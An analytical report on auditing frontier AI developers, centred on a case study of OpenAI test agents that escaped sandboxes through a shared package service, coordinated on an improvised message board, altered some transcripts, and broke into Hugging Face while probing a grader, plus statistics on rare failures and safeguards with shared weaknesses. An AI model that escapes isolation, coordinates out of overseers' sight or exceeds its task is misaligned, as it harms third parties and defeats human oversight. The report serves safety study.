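Being paid by the developer threatens an auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for a developer's contracts may start to approve whatever they see, and say this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. The money could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry, though there is little evidence yet about which would work best.

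METR says it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it does accept access and free use of models from developers. It therefore still depends on them, because it can't assess the next model if a developer stops cooperating. Assessors funded by an industry levy would have the same problem. Setting the same access terms for every assessor would help more, since a developer could not quietly offer better access to a friendlier one.

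Embedded assessors may also come to think like the people around them, which is often called cultural capture. This is especially dangerous in a search for latent conditions, because the assessors could grow used to the same faults as the staff. METR has shown that it will criticise a company it works with. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. That is a good sign, but a document review is weaker evidence of how six people will behave after a year in Anthropic's offices. METR could rotate its team and have colleagues who have never worked there review the same evidence.

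Redaction raises a different problem, because others may be unable to check even an honest assessment. On 5 November METR published a separate study of how quickly Anthropic's AI development was speeding up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said the public version omitted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

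By contrast, METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, the participating companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers adjust their confidence without seeing what was removed. Developers have secrets to protect, and they fear that evaluators could pass them to rivals. But McCandlish's argument applies best to techniques that speed up research, and is much weaker for a finding that nobody reviewed 40 alerts, which a report can describe without helping a competitor.

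The shortage of experts may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing frontier AI from outside, including about 15 to 20 at Apollo and 21 to 50 at METR. If those figures still held in the autumn, a team of six would be 30 to 40% of Apollo's assessors or 12 to 29% of METR's.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He said they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that large banks get teams of resident examiners with rotating staff. He is right that six people can't cover everything, but they could still trace 20 alerts or test whether a pause order works. They could also bring in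 accountants, network engineers and workplace safety specialists, since much of an organisational audit doesn't require machine learning expertise. Their report should list what they did not examine.

### What the law requires

Laws on frontier AI can require a developer to publish a description of its practices or to let someone else check them. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly requires publication. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, goes further.

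| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Large frontier developers | Developers that sign the Code, for their most capable models |
| Duty to publish or report | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents and risks from internal use to the state | Give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model; report serious incidents |
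| Duty to let outsiders check | None; the developer must describe how it uses outside assessors | Independent external evaluation of models, with exceptions |

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to colleagues with the power to address it. The law does not list outside assessors among the recipients of protected reports, so it may offer little help to someone in Korbak's position.

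Another Californian bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify the models of developers who volunteered. Certified developers could have used the certificate as a defence if someone sued over harm the model had caused. That would have given developers a reason to seek an audit without requiring one, but it might also have tempted them to choose the most lenient body.

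Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Brundage and colleagues note that signatories need external evaluation only if they can find qualified assessors, so the shortage of experts also weakens the legal duty. When they wrote, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

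The external evaluations cover models, so an assessor could complete one without learning who is allowed to pause a training run. The Code's eighth commitment covers the organisation. It requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their own risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues explain that companies can decide who does this, so an internal audit team could be enough.

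In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that President Trump called "morally binding". According to IT Pro, OpenAI had agreed under the Accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, and it linked its November agreements to the Accord. The pledge may therefore have helped Apollo gain access, but it gives Apollo no enforceable right to examine a second training run.

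## Could an audit have found the conditions behind the July 2026 Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case is useful for judging pre-incident audits because two long accounts of it appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's 37-page *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines what the agents did and why.

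### What happened

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Each of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym requires a model to turn a software weakness into a working attack. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model, which did most of the damage, had been trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers, because refusals would have kept it from measuring how well the models could attack.

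The developer relied on isolation to make this safe. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, without direct access to the internet or to agents working on other tasks. But the agents needed software packages, which many sandboxes got from the same internal service. Agents began leaving messages for one another on this service, and later used flaws in it to reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
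|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet through the shared service and fails |
| 12–13 May | Agents leave notes for one another on the service, which becomes an improvised message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time an OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test gain administrator powers over the service |
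| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the test and the message board, and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes the service crash; staff discover the administrator-level compromise and take the service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
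| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board in five days, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of the worker programs that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

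OpenAI describes agents that were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the grader to check how they had obtained them. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not built such a check. If they are right about the motive, keeping the answers off the internet might not have prevented the attack.

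The message board also made the failure much larger by spreading one agent's discovery, which would otherwise have stayed in that agent's sandbox. During the main phase of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

### What the two accounts cover

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had access to the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They accepted no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, some of which the agents had altered in places. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

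OpenAI set 26 June to 13 July as the period for Wijk and colleagues to examine, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Either way, the review's scope excluded the events in May and how OpenAI's staff investigated and responded. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

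Most of what the public knows about the weeks before the attack comes from OpenAI alone. The company limited its report to technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The report leaves out what an auditor of the organisation would most want to know, such as who saw the agents' messages in May and whom they told.

### Which conditions could an auditor have found?

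The table below is the author's analysis, based on the facts in the two reports. OpenAI has not published most of the underlying records, so the second column includes some records that a company like OpenAI would normally have.

| Contributing condition | Record that probably existed before the breach | Audit method that could have led to it | Could an auditor have judged its importance then? |
|---|---|---|---|
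| **Technical:** many sandboxes shared one service and one set of credentials | Network settings, and files that agents had written to the service since 20 April | Hazard analysis, then a check of whether one sandbox can leave a file that another can read | Yes, because shared storage undermines isolation even if the software has no flaws |
| **Technical:** training rewarded some agents for getting around their environment's limits | Training transcripts and scores | Reading attempts on tasks where scores jumped | Partly; the habit was visible, but not what it would lead to |
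| **Technical:** no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Past test results | Having experts attempt a sample of the failed tasks | Probably not, because it looked like a problem of measurement |
| **Procedural:** some safeguards were off during the tests | Test plans and settings | Hazard analysis of the safeguards that remained | Partly; isolation clearly mattered more, but OpenAI had not measured how much more |
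| **Procedural:** monitoring of the chain of thought focused on coding and largely left out research work | List of monitored systems | Planting harmless actions and counting how many reach a monitor | Yes, because these tests were among the riskiest work in the company |
| **Organisational:** a team saw messages and internet access in May, but the problem continued | Logs, and whatever the team wrote down | Interviews, and tracing what happened to the warning | Yes, because the agents had already broken out of isolation |
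| **Organisational:** staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June | The alert and the notes on how staff resolved it | Following one old alert from start to finish | Yes, at least enough to ask a senior person to decide |
| **Organisational:** leaders did not know about the message board when OpenAI repaired the service | None before July; repair records from 5 July | Review of the repair before tests resumed | Yes, but the auditor would have had only about two days |

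The shared service is the strongest case for an audit. In May the agents created their message board using credentials OpenAI had given them, without needing a software flaw, so an auditor could have found the weakness without special skill in attacking software. The auditor would only have needed to ask what two supposedly isolated agents shared, then place a file from one sandbox and look for it from another. The flaws that let agents reach the internet were harder to find, since some were unknown even to the company that made the software.

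The monitoring gap was probably just as easy to find, provided the auditor asked about the whole company. The auditor would have had to start from a list of everything agents did at OpenAI and mark which activities had a monitor. OpenAI's coverage figure for internal coding traffic would not have revealed the gap, because a cybersecurity test is a different kind of work.

The case that an audit could have found the problem is weakest for the unsolved tasks. They turned out to matter a great deal, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had ever solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one, but nobody could have calculated that before the board existed. The ExploitGym paper had said that some tasks might be impossible, and most auditors would have concluded that the test understated what models could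 do. The transcript from 8 May did link an impossible task to an attempted escape, but it was one of millions. Nor is it certain how many of the 198 unsolved tasks are impossible, since some may only be very hard.

The organisational conditions are harder to excuse. An internal team noticed the messages in late May, about six weeks before the attack. On 27 June, the people investigating the alert correctly identified the message board and the test behind it. After the crash on 4 July, the people who repaired the service investigated further and found that agents had taken administrator control of it. Yet OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or grasp its significance.

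An auditor could have taken the alert of 27 June and asked whether anyone had reported something similar about the same service. That should have led to the team that saw the messages in May. A compliance check might have missed the connection, because OpenAI had apparently not specified which agent behaviour staff had to escalate. It has since begun to write such rules, which cover unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around isolation.

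By OpenAI's own account, the company had at least three warnings before the breach, which it has called a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The last came less than a week before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of them.

### Would finding them have prevented the attack?

An auditor who finds a latent condition still has to recommend a repair that works, and OpenAI's first repair failed. On 5 and 6 July, the company removed the shared credentials from new research work, blocked the known weak points and rebuilt the service. Agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents needed only permission to install packages to create the new message board.

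If an auditor had recommended in June that OpenAI remove the shared credentials, OpenAI might well have made the same repair, with the same result. To prevent the attack, it would probably have had to stop isolated agents from sharing the service at all, or keep the tests closed until someone had tried hard to break out of the rebuilt version. After the breach, OpenAI cut research sandboxes off from the service and later removed the service from that environment. Either step might have seemed excessive in June, when the agents had done no known damage outside OpenAI.

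Removing the service might not have been enough either, because training in the earlier weeks may have made the research model more likely to look for another channel. OpenAI reports that the model's training overlapped with the period when the first message board and the route to the internet were open. In one training run that contributed to the model, sharing information through unauthorised channels became more serious as training went on. An auditor who found the board in June should have asked which models had trained while it existed, and whether any of them were about to enter a high-risk test.

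OpenAI also argues that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had already studied the incident closely when it made this claim, and it did not say how many false alarms the monitoring produces on an ordinary day.

Somebody also has to stop the test after an alert, and nobody did after the one on 27 June. On 19 July, the first steps to stop the tests came about five and a half hours after the alert, and in that time agents took control of more of OpenAI's own systems. An auditor who had timed an emergency stop in June could have found how slow the process was without knowing anything about message boards or Hugging Face.

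In one test OpenAI ran after the incident, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when they had the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The result suggests that switching off these safeguards was a large risk, but OpenAI designed the test after it knew which behaviour to look for. An auditor in June could have recommended such a test but couldn't have known the result, and OpenAI would still have had a good reason to test the models without the safeguards.

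### How hindsight distorts the answer

Once people know that an event happened, they tend to see it as more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias affects both which records look important and how people judge the decisions behind them. A reader who knows about the attack will see the alert of 27 June as an obvious warning, but the person on call saw one alert, in a company where agents in cybersecurity tests are supposed to behave like attackers.

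OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that the company wrote "could" instead of "should", and argues that nobody can dismiss models that message each other or reach the internet. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI did, since an earlier response might have been another repair that failed.

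Counting similar warnings that led to nothing would help to decide between "could" and "should". Suppose OpenAI's staff dealt with 150 alerts of the same severity in the first half of 2026, and only one preceded a serious breach. Stopping a test after every alert would then have meant 149 unnecessary stops, and letting this one continue would look like a reasonable decision that turned out badly. But suppose instead that only four of the 150 alerts involved agents getting outside their sandboxes, and two of those four led to a serious compromise. The records would then support a much narrower rule of stopping a test only when an agent gets outside its sandbox, which would have required four stops. OpenAI has not published such a count.

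A fairer exercise would also limit the auditor to what OpenAI's staff could see on 6 July, the day before the tests resumed. This would exclude much of the evidence about training, because OpenAI found it later by searching millions of transcripts with methods it had improved after learning what to look for. The auditor would still have the May observation, the June alert and the damage that staff found after the crash.

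The auditor could then mix these records with similar ones from 19 other tests and give them all to reviewers who don't know which test ended in a breach. Each reviewer would choose which three tests they would stop and explain why. If most of them chose ExploitGym, that would be fairly strong evidence that its importance was visible at the time. If they chose it no more often than the other tests, the condition might have been easy to find but hard to rank. The reviewers would need to have missed the news about Hugging Face, or the auditor would have to disguise the details, which would be difficult for such a famous case.

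Reviewers should also have to state the downsides of what they recommend, because it is easy to demand every possible precaution when they know the outcome of only one of the 20 tests. Delaying one cybersecurity test for a week is a minor setback if it prevents a break-in, but delaying all 20 might leave a developer unsure what its next model can do.

Some of the criticism still holds after these corrections. OpenAI had switched off other safeguards because it expected isolation to contain the agents. By late May its staff had evidence that isolation had failed in some of its research work, and by 27 June they had evidence of a similar failure in ExploitGym itself. They could have seen from this evidence that the argument for running the test no longer held, without predicting an attack on Hugging Face. A rule that any escape pauses the test until someone approves a new argument would have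 applied on 27 June. A good auditor could have recommended that rule before the first escape.

### Was the breach foreseeable?

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the preceding weeks, and that the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, impose penalties and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

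Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply to the suit. Drew Pusateri, a the company's spokesman, said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's detailed published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. This is a fair point about whether OpenAI is unusual, but it doesn't address whether the company could have foreseen the attack. If every lab had identified the problem, the state's argument might even be stronger. OpenAI came closer to an answer in its technical report, where it blamed a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

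By June, another escape through the shared service was foreseeable, because agents had already used it to reach the internet. It was much harder to foresee that about 700 agents would cooperate to attack a particular company for information about a grader. Reason's distinction between latent conditions and active failures applies here. An auditor needs to foresee only the general kind of harm to justify a repair, though a court may apply a different standard.

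IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI itself reported the more than 80 losses of control, and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The part of the complaint that introduces the figure doesn't say when each case happened, how serious it was or when OpenAI discovered it. If staff knew about, say, 40 of them before July, the state would have a much stronger argument that the attack was foreseeable. If OpenAI found most of them only when it searched old transcripts in August, they would be better evidence of poor monitoring than of staff ignoring known problems.

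Bonta's office says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance. If the case goes ahead, the state could seek the notes of the team that saw the messages in May and the file on the alert of 27 June. Those records would be the best evidence of what an auditor could have learned before the attack.

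## How much can an audit say about failures too rare to observe?

By late June 2026, an auditor at OpenAI could have found records of agents escaping their sandboxes. Other failures leave no record before they do harm, because they happen once in a million uses and nobody has run enough tests to see one. An auditor who sees a long run of tests without a failure needs to work out how high the failure rate could still be.

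### What a run of clean tests proves

Let p be the probability that a model fails in any one trial, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a high rate. At 95% confidence, an auditor rules out every rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

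p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures that rate would cause in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | about 295,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | about 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | about 1 |

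A model that passes 10,000 trials without a failure could still fail up to about 3,000 times in 10 million uses. It might also never fail, and the trials can't show which is the case.

Measuring a low failure rate takes even more trials than showing that it is below a given limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million would take about 10 million trials. About 300,000 trials without a failure would be enough to show that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000.

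The calculation also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the upper bound doubles, and 10,000 trials with no detected failures rule out only failure rates above about six in 10,000.

### Why tests of AI systems usually prove less

Trials of an AI system are rarely independent. A developer might report 10,000 trials that consist of 100 prompts run 100 times each. If failure depends mainly on the prompt, the auditor effectively has 100 independent cases, and even if no trial failed, 3% of all prompts could still cause failures.

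Kim and colleagues found that failures do cluster this way, at least in school mathematics. They gave three small models about 100,000 versions of each of several problems, with different names and numbers. On one problem, about 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when one fraction was 2/7. A test set without that fraction would have made the model look several times more reliable than it was. Arithmetic errors are very different from dangerous behaviour, but a similar pattern in dangerous behaviour would be worrying, because one customer's software might send the triggering input with every request.

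Uses of a model can also influence one another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced each other through their message board, and a failure rate measured on isolated agents would not have predicted that hundreds would join the attack.

Test prompts may not resemble real ones either. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. The worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the typical effect, but someone who tested only the original wording would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong, even after thousands of attempts. A model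 may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

### Simulating live use before release

Using real conversations makes a test more representative. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Staff take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader then counts how often each kind of misbehaviour appears, and staff use these counts to forecast the rates after release. Once the model is released, they repeat the count on live conversations to check the forecast.

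For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the live results. Among kinds whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, where both methods applied. The simulation was better than a much simpler forecast, that nothing would change from the previous model, for 11 of the 20 kinds but not overall.

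The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and live software, and say they have since corrected the main difference. An auditor can check this claim by asking for the next model's forecasts, with proof of when staff finalized them.

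The rule of three also limits simulation. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers set a detection threshold of about 0.003%, the rule's result for 100,000 clean conversations. A behaviour just below that threshold could still appear about 30,000 times in a billion conversations. They acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

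Outsiders can run a weaker version of the test using public data. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. That is surprisingly good for ordinary chat, but it is little evidence of how well the forecasts would work for agents with new tools, because old conversations contain no examples of their use.

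### Estimating rates too low to sample

Researchers can also use importance sampling, which means deliberately making failures more common in the test and then correcting the estimate to account for this. Suppose an auditor suspects that a kind of request making up one in 10,000 of all requests is dangerous. The auditor tests 1,000 of these requests, and 100 produce a failure. This kind of request therefore adds an estimated 10% of one in 10,000, or one in 100,000, to the overall failure rate. With ordinary random sampling, the auditor would need about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure of this kind.

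Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to show up in ordinary sampling. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers and looked at how often random input would produce a particular word fragment. They first measured these probabilities directly, with about 4.3 billion samples for each combination of model and input type. They then tested how well each method could estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion from only about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling was the most accurate. A second approach fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated to unseen cases. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling, and it does not require finding an input that causes the failure.

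Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to harmful answers from larger open models. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled its answers, and gave less weight to answers that the alteration had made more likely. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that sampling one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

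This method requires the model's weights, so an auditor who can only use the model through an interface can't apply it. It also requires a reliable judge of harm. Kim and colleagues' method instead learns which inputs cause failures and concentrates the test on them, which reduced the number of runs by a factor of up to 156. But it only works if testing produces some failures to learn from. The researchers left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to detect, which are the cases an auditor of rare failures would care about most.

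Another approach estimates the probability of a rare failure in steps. The auditor runs a few hundred prompts, keeps the worst 10%, creates variations that are at least as bad, and keeps the worst 10% of those. If the fourth selection reaches the failure, the failure's probability is about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied such a method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their internals, sometimes with as few as 200 runs. For these two models, it measured only excessively long answers, which are easy to score by degree. The prompts were artificial strings built from another model's vocabulary, and the researchers warn that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Stepwise methods are harder to use for a failure that gives no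 sign of getting closer, such as when a model behaves perfectly until it sees a certain password.

Estimates of rare failures can be dangerously low. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that methods which search for triggering inputs often find none and estimate the probability as exactly zero. They tested a stepwise method that works on a model's internal activity, again on tiny models, and compared it with one of Wu and Hilton's methods that tends to overestimate. Their method was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but the older method could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably choose the method that tends to overestimate.

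### Forecasting from the worst cases seen so far

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict how a model would behave in a large deployment from a small test in which it had not yet failed. They started from the fact that each request has its own probability of producing a bad answer. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a large deployment contains many more requests than the test, so it is likely to include some that are riskier than any tested.

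They found that the highest probabilities grow in a fairly regular way. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n exceeds. Then, approximately,

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten most dangerous requests in the test. For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase, the worst request in 10,000 will have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. A developer could see this coming without having observed a single bad answer.

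The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 requests, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the right answer 86% of the time. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by far more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the worst, underestimated it 72% of the time.

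Jones and colleagues made forecasts for deployments at most about 1,000 times larger than the test, and they assumed that people would send the same kinds of requests in both. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but this is hard to check. The forecast works if the worst requests in deployment are more extreme versions of the worst ones in the test. Latent conditions in particular may not fit this pattern. A dormant fault that only one unusual input can activate may leave no trace in the other requests, and the forecast will then miss it.

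### Ultra-reliable software and shared conditions

Aviation engineers faced similar limits. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot show that software is as reliable as an airliner's flight controls need to be. A common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342 years with 1,000 computers running day and night.

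Butler and Finelli considered two ways around this. Engineers could fix faults as they appeared and extrapolate from the improving trend, but the trend would have to continue far beyond anything they had observed. Or several teams could write the same program separately, and the aircraft could use the majority output. Multiplying the programs' failure rates gives a very small number, but it is valid only if the programs fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 separately written versions of a program and found that they failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. Butler and Finelli added that proving independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system.

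AI developers face the same temptation when they combine safeguards. Imagine that a filter, a monitor and a human reviewer each miss 10% of harmful actions. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, get past all three. Now add one shared condition that disables all of them in 5% of cases, perhaps because all three rely on the same log and the log sometimes loses entries. The share that gets through is

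0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%.

That is 51 times as many. Reducing each safeguard's miss rate from 10% to 1% lowers the total only from 5.1% to 5.0%, while halving the frequency of the shared condition lowers it to 2.6%. An auditor with a week to spare should therefore usually spend it finding out what the safeguards share rather than testing the best one again.

Testing the safeguards separately can hide the problem even if the tests include the shared condition. Each safeguard would miss 14.5% of harmful actions, and an auditor who multiplied the three figures would expect only 0.3% to get through. It is better to send the same 1,000 harmless test actions through the safeguards and count how many get past all three. About one should get through if the safeguards are independent, compared with about 51 if they have the shared condition. An auditor could see that difference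 without knowing its cause.

The figures also have to remain accurate. Kroll and colleagues note that engineers usually state failure probabilities for properly maintained parts, and that risk models seldom account for the maintenance. Similarly, a monitor's 10% miss rate holds only while somebody keeps adapting the monitor to new models.

### What a clean audit proves

An audit can miss a latent condition that is present. Suppose 50 of 100 developers have a particular condition, and an audit has a 60% chance of finding it where it exists and never reports it where it doesn't. The audit finds the condition at 30 developers. The other 70 get a clean result, but 20 of them have the condition. A clean audit therefore reduces the probability that a developer has the condition from 50% to 20/70, or about 29%.

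As a formula, with a prior probability q and a detection rate d, the probability after a clean audit is

q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)].

| Chance that the audit finds the condition | Prior 20% | Prior 50% | Prior 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 41% | 74% |
| 60% | 9% | 29% | 62% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% | 29% |

These figures are for one condition. If an audit looked for 20 different conditions, each with a 50% prior and a 60% detection rate, and found none of them, about six would probably still be there.

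Nobody knows the detection rate of an audit of an AI developer. A developer could estimate it by planting harmless faults, such as an expired permission or a grader that accepts empty programs, and counting how many the auditors find. If they found 12 of 20, the estimate would be 60%, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. The 29% in the example would then become a range from 16% to 39%. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones, because developers can only plant faults that someone has thought of.

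A second audit helps only if it can find what the first one missed. If it has an independent 60% chance of finding a latent failure condition, two clean audits reduce the probability that one exists from 50% to about 14%. If the second team interviews the same people and reads the same documents, it may well have the same blind spots, and the probability could stay near the 29% that remained after the first audit. Auditors, like safeguards, can fail from a common cause. A company commissioning a second audit should therefore choose auditors who work differently, for example a team that tests live systems after one that mostly interviewed staff.

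### Learning from precursors

To learn about accidents that rarely happen, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. The programme examines events at power plants that could have been steps towards reactor core damage. Core damage accidents have been too rare to estimate their frequency reliably by counting, but events in which some safeguards failed and the rest held are much more common.

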